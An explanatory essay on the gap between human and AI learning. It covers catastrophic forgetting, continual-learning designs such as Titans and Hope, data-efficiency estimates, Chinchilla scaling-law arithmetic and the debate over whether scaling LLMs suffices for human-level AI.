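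The advantage came partly from deliberately difficult simulations. The team told the simulator to leave complete answers out of its search results, so the model had to search further. In another experiment, ordinary simulated practice with software tools lowered the score on one test from 32.4% to 31.5%, while practice with planned faults and missing results raised it to 36.1%.

Some researchers use LLMs to predict the results of AI experiments before running them. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system that predicts results from a record of earlier experiments and runs only a few of the most promising proposals. LLM training therefore now includes imagined trial, at least in research and in text environments. Companies publish too little about their flagship models to show how much they use imagined trial, and nobody has demonstrated a world model that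 covers the full range of situations in which people use LLMs.

### Rewards supplied by evolution

A learner also needs a measure of success. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns points to outcomes. In other kinds of training, such as next-word prediction, a loss function measures error. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher, proposed in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these functions may be evolution's main contribution to human learning. On this view, the brain's general learning method could be fairly simple, while the genome supplies many specific goals that direct it towards learning useful things.

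An LLM's pre-training uses the same measure of error for all text, whether it is a recipe or a proof. A baby is driven by hunger, pain, curiosity and an interest in other people, and some of these become more or less important as it grows. An interest in faces, for example, makes a baby look at the people it can learn most from. The genome has only about three billion letters, far too few to list the strengths of 100 trillion synapses, but a drive like this might take few letters to encode.

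Curiosity provides the best evidence from AI. A program can add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

total reward = points in the game + bonus ÷ √(number of visits)

If the program earns a bonus of 1 the first time it visits a room, it earns 0.1 on the hundredth visit, so it keeps exploring even when the game gives no points. Agent57, which used more elaborate rewards for novelty, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a larger Atari set, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where earlier programs often scored nothing. But Agent57 needed vastly more than two hours of play, so better rewards alone did not make it as sample-efficient as a human.

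Byrnes has written extensively about how to design reward functions, mainly because they affect whether an AI would have safe goals. His critic understands him to doubt that they explain much of the difference in ability between brains and AI, and to think it matters more that the brain has a much better way of learning and using a world model, which AI researchers have yet to discover.

If Marblestone is right, giving today's algorithms a richer set of rewards should make them learn much faster across many tasks. If Byrnes is right, richer rewards should help only modestly until the learning method changes. The evidence from curiosity favours Marblestone, but only for games that rarely give points, which are a narrow class of problem. Even if rewards are the answer, finding the right ones may take a lot of work. Evolution tested its versions on countless animals over hundreds of millions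 of years, and engineers would have to design or search for substitutes.

### Why networks forget

Training a network on a new task can destroy what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a unit with weights of 1 and 1 has learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and must now learn to output 0 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the unit now outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would give the right output in both cases, so the unit forgets because it is trained only on the new case. Training would find those weights if it alternated between the two cases.

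The brain seems to avoid this by using the hippocampus for fast storage. Memories there occupy groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory disturbs few old ones, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The cortex changes more slowly and works more like an artificial network. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes one mechanism for such fast learning, which links events over longer periods than the familiar rule that "neurons that fire together wire together" allows.

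The hippocampus may then train the cortex through replay. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another. While it rests or sleeps, the same cells often fire again in the same order, repeating seconds of activity in a fraction of a second. Rats remember mazes less well when researchers interrupt this replay. Replay could mix recent memories with older ones, like alternating between the two questions in the example, and so let the cortex learn without forgetting. The interruption experiments show that replay helps memory, but not that it works by mixing memories.

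Even single cells may have some protection against forgetting. Infobae's *El hallazgo que cambia la forma de entender cómo las neuronas almacenan* (2026) reports an experiment in which mice searched for drops of water in a virtual environment. When researchers moved the water, the cell bodies of place cells adapted immediately, while some of their dendrites kept the old pattern. One neuron might therefore hold both an old memory and a new one.

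### Substitutes for lasting memory

AI companies mostly work around forgetting by leaving the main model unchanged and giving it text. Besides saved notes, an LLM can use a searchable database or a very long document, and several models accept one to two million tokens. When the text grows too long, agents summarise their work and continue from the summary. Some learn to handle a subtask separately and keep only its result, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says can reduce the text they need to a tenth.

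These methods preserve facts and instructions well. They may be less suited to teaching a skill that takes months of practice, because the model can only combine abilities it already has. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Transformer, thinks this distinction will not matter and that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

Developers can also freeze a model's original weights and train a small set of extra ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This protects old knowledge but suits only modest changes. For larger updates, developers mix old training data with new, much as the brain may do through replay. Developers do both before the model goes into use.

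Two designs from Google Research, Titans and Hope, keep learning during use. Titans attaches a small memory network to the main model. When the text contains something surprising, a small step of gradient descent stores it in the memory network's weights, while the main model stays fixed. Hope has blocks of weights that change at different speeds, so fast blocks can pick up new information while slow ones preserve older knowledge. In one test, a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text it was given. An ordinary LLM forgot much of the first language when it was given the second. Adding three levels of memory almost restored its original performance.

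These experiments used models of at most about eight billion parameters. Scaling them up would be awkward because companies save money by running many users' requests through the same weights, and a model that learned from each user would need separate weights for each. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Hope probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". He thinks human-level learning also requires a system to find its own training data and work out what problem it faces.

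Later results from 2026 show progress on adding facts. In November, Inc. Russia reported on Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech that turns news into practice articles and questions, then trains a model on them. The researchers tested it on invented events from 2030 to 2035, which no model could have seen. With Synapse, Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 73.7% of questions correctly, compared with 63.3% with one of the best alternative methods. Google's Gemma 3 reached 79.1%, compared with 53.7%. Synapse did particularly well on questions that required connecting several events, but searching a database still worked better for exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed.

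Models can now also edit weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that used practice problems to choose changes to its own weights, without gradient descent. The best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In separate work, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, this edit fixed a known fault, and the models Astra worked on were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

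Direct editing may become a new way to improve models, but it has not yet produced learning that accumulates. The 27-billion-parameter model started every session from its original weights, so it never built one improvement on another. Synapse's developers have not tested it on a continuing stream of real news. A person learning a job has to keep taking in new information and build on earlier lessons, while still remembering how to do everything else.

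## How much data people and AI systems need

People seem to need far less data than neural networks to reach a given level of skill. Many who think AI lacks an important algorithm point to this advantage in sample efficiency. The size of the advantage depends on what counts as data and on the learner's prior, meaning what it assumes or represents before it starts a new task.

A player who has to work out which of 1,024 possible rules governs a game needs ten trials if each trial eliminates half of the remaining rules (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A second player who knows from similar games that only eight of the rules are plausible needs three. Both learn in the same way, but someone who counted only trials would think the second player had a better method. A ratio between the amounts of data a person and an AI system need is just as misleading unless the reader knows what information each started with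 and whether the data are words, images or attempts at a task.

### From a thousand to a million

Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years, at 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words, which Patel rounds to 200 million. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, but correcting for this changes the ratio by less than a factor of two.

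Patel's estimate of human data may be too high. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a range of 2 to 7 million words a year for children, which would give 36 to 126 million over 18 years. Reading could account for some of the difference.

A much smaller ratio, a factor of a thousand, comes from a 2026 conversation among the leaders of Google's Gemini project. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* attributes it to Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, though some people credit Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. The transcript sometimes mislabels speakers, and attributes the same joke about having twins to two people, but it is probably right about this remark. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a February 2025 interview with Patel, Shazeer had already said that a person sees a billion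 tokens, and the 2026 remark uses the same figure.

The speaker said that a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime, while a model trains on trillions. The factor of a thousand comes from comparing a billion words with one trillion. With 10 to 100 trillion training words, the factor would be 10,000 to 100,000. The thousand is therefore a round number from a conversation rather than a measurement.

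### Evolution and the size of the genome

Koray Kavukcuoglu, another Gemini leader, objected that evolution had pre-trained people. The reply was that the "source code" is quite small. Patel makes the same argument at greater length, and it is easy to check.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries 2 bits and the whole genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a full byte per letter.) A brain with 100 trillion synapses, at 4.7 bits each, stores 470 trillion bits, about 78,000 times as much. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough figure for the largest ones, takes up 10 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, about 13,000 times as much as the genome. Evolution therefore cannot have passed on anything like a trained network. Patel adds that only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins, though other parts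 control when and where genes are active.

The calculation doesn't rule out a powerful prior, since a short rule can save a lot of data. In the game with 1,024 rules, the knowledge that eliminated all but eight might fit in a sentence. 750 megabytes is also much larger than the code that trains an LLM, which can be a few hundred lines long. Patel accepts that evolution may have found good loss functions and learning settings, while the equivalent of training the parameters happens within a lifetime.

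Byrnes's critic on LessWrong, who thinks most of the sample-efficiency gap disappears on closer inspection, agrees that citing "evolution" explains little on its own. Whatever evolution supplied has to fit in the genome and do a specific job, such as setting up the brain's structure or its rewards. Patel concludes from the genome's small size that people really do learn efficiently, while the critic gives more weight to how much searching evolution did to find what the genome encodes.

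### Counting what children see

Children also see, hear and touch things, and a count of words leaves all of this out. Patel puts the total, including the senses, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still far below what the largest models read. Byrnes's critic gets a very different answer by counting the bits that leave the eyes up to age 12:

1 million fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

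The factor of 1.2 accounts for the second eye, which sees nearly the same scene as the first. The rate per fibre comes from measurements on guinea pigs. At about 4 bits per token, 40 trillion tokens hold 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much data through the eyes as a leading open model was trained on.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand or more, mainly because they treat repetition differently. If Patel's total is 100 billion tokens, it equals about 260 tokens per waking second, while the critic's figure is equivalent to 3 million. A child who sits in the same room for an hour receives billions of bits from the retina, but almost all of them describe furniture that hasn't moved. The critic acknowledges that the calculation doesn't remove this repetition. A fair count would include only what was new to the child, and nobody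 has a good way to measure that.

Blind people provide a better test than either count. Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people born blind are not far less capable than sighted people, except at things that require sight, which suggests that children don't rely on visual data to make up for the trillions of words they never read. Byrnes says the same of people who are both deaf and blind. Patel notes that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, with no loss of general intelligence. Byrnes also notes that a fair comparison between models and sighted people would have to include the images and video that models train on.

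This is strong evidence against the idea that the sheer quantity of sensory data explains human learning. It is weaker evidence against the value of the senses, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears what happens. Those experiences may teach the same ideas about objects and causes from much less data. They also let the child choose what to try next, which Dean suggested in the 2025 interview is part of why people learn efficiently. An infant learns about gravity by dropping things, and would find it much harder to learn only by watching.

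### Games without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a game in which players had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster, without being told the goal. They then redrew the game to hide familiar cues, leaving its structure and shortest solution unchanged. Each version had 120 new players.

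| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects given misleading appearances, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain objects hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
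| All these kinds of object cue hidden | 20 | 40 |

Very general knowledge mattered most. Players did worse when they could not rely on the ideas that distinct objects are worth investigating and that similar-looking things behave alike than when they could not recognise a key or a ladder. Infants also acquire these general ideas first. They have a primitive notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they recognise particular objects quickly only at around 18 to 24 months.

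The 20-minute average probably understates how hard the last version was. The game stopped after 30 minutes, and so many players gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

Even with cues hidden, people needed far fewer actions than a program that learns from scratch. On a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions, or about 6,500 after the researchers changed its appearance to hide what objects were and did. A curiosity-driven reinforcement learning program needed about 4 million with either appearance. The change cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. Even if people had slowed down elevenfold, as they did when the larger game lost all its object cues, the program would still have needed over 100 times as many actions.

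Part of that remaining advantage comes from priors that the redrawn games did not remove. Players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left, and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they had great trouble finishing the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The program is also from 2018, and newer ones such as EfficientZero V2 learn from much less play. The experiment shows that priors account for a good part of the human advantage in games, but it cannot show how much would remain without them.

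The program had a prior too. It took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network applies the same learned filters everywhere on the screen. Priors can also be harmful. In another game, 30 people went straight to a princess and missed hidden rewards along the way, while a program that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward.

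In the discussion of the critic's essay, one reader pointed to a system that learned Atari-style games nearly as fast as people. Its designers had given it ready-made concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. Another reader replied that the system did not use deep learning, so its results did not show whether deep learning could do the same. The system's performance suggests that people may not need an exotic learning method to be good at games. But engineers would still need a way for a network to acquire such concepts without someone writing them in.

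### Learning to drive

A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel acknowledges that the teenager also has 16 years of experience of how objects move, but argues that even counting those years, the teenager needs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

The calculation works for Tesla. A person is awake for about 93,000 hours in sixteen years. By the critic's figures, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles while supervising its software. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as long. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles amount to only about 70 times the person's waking hours, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. These ratios are rough because the companies may not train on every mile their cars drive.

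The critic thinks much of this data makes up for the networks being small. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while a brain has thousands of times as many synapses.

Byrnes agrees that comparing 20 or 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's whole training set is unfair, but thinks a fair comparison would still favour the brain. As far as he knows, no general learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He argues that if one existed, companies would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what they did.

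The critic replies that such a system might be too large for a car and would need more computing power, but concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. The critic gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could match human drivers after roughly two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this. This disagreement is more useful than the one about ratios because an experiment could settle it.

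### Language from a child's supply of words

The BabyLM Challenge makes the comparison fairer for language. Since 2023, researchers have competed to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). A child who hears 2 to 7 million words a year will have heard 26 to 91 million by age 13. The organisers include a large share of transcribed speech in the training data because children mostly learn from conversation.

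The rules restrict how many words models can train on, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that models may go through the text ten times and that there is no limit on computation. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the computing power entrants used in training and how well their models did. If more computation gets more out of the same words, some of the inefficiency of ordinary LLMs comes from companies choosing to save computing power because they had plenty of text.

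Better methods helped too. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the most consistent gains in the first challenge came from changing the network's design and training objective, preparing the text carefully and tuning the training settings. Computing power did not fully explain the results of the 2025 challenge, which *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) takes as a sign that some methods produced real gains. The winners included a mixture-of-experts model, a model that learned through interaction and reinforcement learning, and a diffusion model, which learns to restore partly hidden or corrupted text. Another winner learned to fill in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training.

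Two popular explanations of how children learn did poorly. Many entrants in all three years tried a curriculum, presenting material in a planned order, such as from simple to complex. This produced a significant improvement in one case in the first challenge, but was not among the most effective approaches in 2025. In the second challenge, entrants could also train on images, but struggled to improve their models with them. This may reflect the models' design more than the value of visual input. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 that covers Dutch and Chinese as well as English.

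BabyLM tests language learning, and a model could do well on it without having most of a 13-year-old's other abilities. One of its main tests checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a slightly altered, ungrammatical version. Progress on such tests is weak evidence of how many words of training text a model would need before it could plan a project or find a flaw in an argument.

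### The cost of each further skill

Patel argues that a pre-trained model needs more teaching and practice than an educated adult to learn a new skill. If the trillions of tokens in pre-training only made up for what people get from evolution and childhood, the two should need about the same amount. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to produce examples, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning, even for ordinary tasks such as turning an old document into a polished Word file. An adult who can already program does not need 100 professors to learn another programming language. In reinforcement learning, the model may also make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

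Byrnes's critic describes models that learn much faster than this. They can often pick up a new notation from one example, use unfamiliar software after reading its manual once, and follow a codebase's conventions within a session. They do this using the text in their input, without any change to their parameters.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different kinds of learning. A model can use a few examples to do a task once, but companies want it to do the task reliably for millions of users without a long manual in every conversation, and that has taken much more data. A person doesn't have to learn the same thing in two such different ways, because the practice that gets them through a task the first time also starts to build a lasting skill. The amount of data needed for each further skill is better evidence of an algorithmic gap than the amount needed for pre-training,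 because differences in what people and models start with affect it much less. Counting the thousands of attempts as data somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the model generates them itself, using computing power rather than new human examples.

Companies have also had little reason to use less text. The critic notes that training on the same text up to four times can work almost as well as having four times as much text, but new text has usually been cheaper. In one experiment the critic cites, researchers trained a model to write new documents related to ones it had read, then added these to the training text. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much original text. In the 2025 interview, Dean proposed going through the world's text 100 times while randomly switching off units to prevent memorisation. He thought this would produce much more capable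 models but would take a lot of computation.

Patel accepts that many uses of AI don't require human sample efficiency. A company can train a model on a common task at enormous expense and spread the cost over billions of uses, which it cannot do with the cost of training an employee. The approach fails when a job regularly involves problems unlike any in the training data. Patel considers software engineering such a job and would bet on more demand for human engineers in 2028 than now.

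### Would a brain-sized model need less data?

Larger models need less data to reach the same error. If a synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of a 5-trillion-parameter model, and Byrnes's critic offers this as one reason people learn from so little. A scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and computing power, makes it possible to estimate how much size could help. The best known comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually called the Chinchilla study after the model they trained:

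error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The researchers found the other values by fitting the formula to hundreds of training runs. The scaling exponents, originally a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, determine how fast the error falls as size and data grow.

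Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D. For a given amount of computing power, the error is lowest when a 1% increase in size would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in data. That happens when

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

so the size term, A/Nᵃ, is b/a times the data term, B/Dᵇ. If the data term is 0.100, the size term is 0.082. With infinitely many parameters, the size term would vanish, and the data term could rise to 0.182 without increasing the total error. Since the data term is proportional to 1/Dᵇ, the model could reach the same error with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. In general:

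largest possible saving in data = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with the original fit in 2024. Their corrected exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, lower the limit to about 7. The same method gives the saving for models of finite size:

| Increase in parameters | Data saving, original exponents | Data saving, corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
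| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times | 6.3 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

Making a 5-trillion-parameter model as large as a brain would therefore cut the data it needs by a factor of four to five. The raw gap, a factor of 50,000 to 500,000, would still be more than 10,000. Patel, who estimates that size could cut the data needed by a factor of about 10 at most, concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. For LLMs that learn from text as they do now, this is a convincing answer to the claim that size alone would make them as sample-efficient as people.

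The result is less conclusive about brain-sized models in general. Patel says that different constants would not change the nature of the result. There would always be a limit, but it could be much higher. If both exponents were 0.1, the limit would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Text does not seem to have such low exponents, but the researchers fitted the law to models with at most about 16 billion parameters. Applying it to 100 trillion parameters assumes that the same pattern holds for models thousands of times larger.

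The limit also assumes that the model starts with the best balance of size and data. Companies often train small models on far more text than that balance calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model's size term is three times its data term, unlimited size would cut the data it needs by a factor of 4^(1/0.28), or about 140. This helps the critic's argument about cars, where companies have to use small networks and a lot of data because the computers are small.

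The law predicts average error on text, which is a poor measure of what people learn. Even early language models were better than people at guessing the next word, so people can't sensibly be placed on the curve. The law also doesn't describe how much data a model needs to learn a new task after pre-training. Larger models might develop better priors and need far fewer examples of each new task, even if their pre-training still took trillions of tokens.

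## The argument that more computing power is not enough

If the scaling law from the Chinchilla study holds for much larger models, an LLM the size of a brain would still need over ten thousand times more text than a person. This doesn't show that more computing power is not enough for human-level AI, since companies may be able to find or generate the text. People who say that it is not enough can mean three different things:

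- The dead-end thesis: present methods cannot reach human-level AI with any amount of computing power.
- The absurd-cost thesis: present methods could reach it, but only with more computing power, data and engineering than anyone could afford.
- The better-algorithms thesis: AI will reach it, but only because algorithms keep improving alongside computing power.

Relying on more computing power alone may be absurdly expensive, and progress may also depend on better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) lists estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three to four each year. Suppose a company's computing power grows fivefold a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After five years, it has 3,125 times as much computing power, and its algorithms are 243 times as efficient.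 With the old algorithms, it would need 243 times as many chips to get the same result, so a training run that costs $10 billion with the improved algorithms would cost about $2.4 trillion.

Whether the dead-end thesis is true depends on what counts as a present method. If the term means a transformer that learns from text and then never changes its parameters, the thesis may well be true, but companies would readily change that design if it held them back. The thesis is a much bolder claim if the term covers anything with an LLM at its core, such as a model that retrains itself each night on what it did during the day.

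### Who holds each view

Yann LeCun, who helped invent the networks behind modern image recognition, left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs. In March 2026 he stated the dead-end thesis. He said LLMs would be useful wherever writing code helps, but "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In June he took a milder position, closer to the absurd-cost thesis. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that he called better language models one possible path, but "kind of a slow way".

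LeCun's main reason is that language is unusually easy to predict. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October that LLMs do well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. For example, people can predict that a tree will stay where it is, but not how every leaf will move. AMI Labs is building world models that predict a simplified description of what will happen and ignore the unpredictable detail.

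Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, wants a bigger change than LeCun does. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that LeCun thinks the first human-level AI may still use deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel in a September 2025 interview that LLMs learn to imitate what people say instead of finding out what happens when they act. He predicted that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He thinks LLMs rely too heavily on human knowledge.

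*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that in a March 2025 survey, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. These researchers may not all agree with critics like LeCun, because someone who expects LLMs to get there through steady improvements in method could have given the same answer. The survey is also older than the results that now provide the best tests.

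Most people who expect LLMs to suffice hold the better-algorithms thesis, and few of them think companies could stop inventing and just buy chips. Alexander argues that if progress with LLMs ever stalled, companies would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, then resume scaling with whichever one worked. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, relies less on new ideas and has suggested that letting models read much longer texts might be enough to replace learning on the job. Byrnes estimated in 2025 that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect a continuous path from LLMs to superhuman AI. He noted that many of them, when asked, agree that methods might change a great deal, but otherwise talk about the future as if they won't.

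Patel comes close to the absurd-cost thesis in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and every job has hundreds of such tasks, so building a training programme for each would cost more than hiring a person. He also cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain comparable to the one from one generation of GPT models to the next. Ord inferred this from a handful of published charts, so it is very uncertain.

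One reader replied that Patel should compare a person with a whole group of AI agents. Suppose an AI system needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a task, but 10,000 copies gather that experience at once and pool it. The group then needs only a tenth of the time a person does. This is a good answer for common tasks such as bookkeeping. It fails when the experience is rare, as in the reader's own example of learning to win a war, because nobody can fight a thousand wars for practice.

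### Byrnes's argument from the cortex

Byrnes set out the most detailed version of the dead-end thesis in a 2025 essay. *My AGI safety research* (2026) repeats his claim that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than LLMs.

The 2025 essay argues that a far better learning algorithm than today's exists. It also states, without much argument, that LLMs will never reach human level. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, because LLMs might still reach human level with a worse algorithm.

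Byrnes's main evidence that a better algorithm exists is the cortex. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers of cells do. A correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that could see, talk, reason and run a company, but the programs people have written from these theories are toys. He concludes that the cortex uses an algorithm nobody has discovered.

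Some readers thought that AI researchers might already have discovered the cortex's algorithm without realising. Brains can't use backpropagation in its usual form, so researchers might not recognise a method they already know when neurons carry it out. One reader quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, as saying that AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Byrnes also overlooks the effect of size. A transformer with only a million parameters would look like a toy too, so a poor simulation may have the right algorithm but too few cells. But if AI already used all of the cortex's method, it would be hard to explain why people learn lasting skills from so few attempts.

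Byrnes argues that the algorithm must be fairly simple, because its design fits in the genome along with instructions for everything else in the body. The algorithm also changed little between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and the people who built computers and rockets. He calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

A brain design simple enough to fit in the genome may still be too complicated to discover in one go. One reader suggested that the brain might depend on 20 separate innovations, each hard to find, which would easily fit in the genome. Evolution works by small changes that are mostly useful straight away, so each innovation should help by itself. If so, researchers who found three or four would already have a better AI, and progress would be gradual, as the better-algorithms thesis predicts. Another reader replied that engineers may find the innovations in a different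 order from evolution. Steam engines improved step by step, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes's third premise is that the cortex is nearly uniform. Roughly the same arrangement of about six layers of cells repeats some 100 million times across it, in areas that handle vision, language and planning. This suggests that one general learning method does all these jobs, and that areas specialise because they receive different inputs. Artificial networks seem to specialise in a similar way, since LLMs develop specialised neurons without anyone assigning their roles.

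That similarity can count against Byrnes. A reader who had built models of the basal ganglia thought that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same thing, which is to build a large predictive model of the world. On this view, LLMs lack whatever the structures beneath the cortex provide, and human-level AI could be an LLM with some extra parts. Byrnes replies that AI researchers already know the useful things these structures do, such as learning to predict rewards, and use them where they help. But researchers can know what a structure does without having a good way to do it themselves. They know roughly what the hippocampus does for memory, for example, but AI companies still mostly have their models rely on notes.

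Byrnes's last premise is that LLMs cannot finish certain projects on their own. Groups of people can plan a company, found it and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue. In 2025 no group of LLMs could do this without people assigning tasks and keeping the project on track. One reader objected that most employees also need a manager to do this. That is true of individuals, but their managers are human too, so the objection doesn't apply to groups. The main weakness of the premise is that it only describes what LLMs could not do in 2025. They might have failed because the method has a basic flaw, or only because they made slightly too many mistakes to keep going for a year.

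### Why has nobody found a better algorithm?

The most common objection to Byrnes is that AI companies have spent enormous sums looking for better methods, so someone would probably have found a far better algorithm if one existed. One reader pointed to rivals of the transformer such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each token with all of them. Their internal designs are quite different, but they perform only roughly as well as the transformer. The reader inferred that most progress comes from scale, whatever the design.

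Another reader pointed out that the rivals could share a limit because developers train all of them by gradient descent to predict much the same text. The missing improvement might be in how a system learns rather than how its layers connect. Design has also mattered before. Byrnes cites a 2020 study in which transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, followed different performance curves as they grew.

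Byrnes accepts that very valuable ideas rarely go unnoticed for years after they become possible, but he gives examples of some that did. People hauled heavy suitcases long before anyone sold suitcases with wheels. Statisticians were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others found a clear framework. Byrnes's main example is the Riemann hypothesis, which has carried a million-dollar prize for years. He doubts that spending billions of dollars would necessarily have solved it. He adds that a problem can be hard to solve even if its answer is short.

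A stronger form of the objection is that a worse version should appear before the full brain-like algorithm, and should already be good enough to attract attention. Byrnes thinks it would attract little, because LLMs become useful quickly by copying human text, while a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go purely by playing against itself. Nobody would pay for the system until it could do something LLMs could not, and by then it would be nearly finished.

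This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory very hard to check in advance, because a lack of promising prototypes is what Byrnes expects. The theory therefore needs support from some limit of LLMs that researchers can test.

### What a model with fixed parameters can learn

Byrnes proposes such a limit in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He imagines training an LLM on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then giving the model several textbooks on the subject as input and asking it questions that go beyond them. Linear algebra is the mathematics of vectors and matrices (tables of numbers), and its ideas build on one another. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however long it reasoned in writing.

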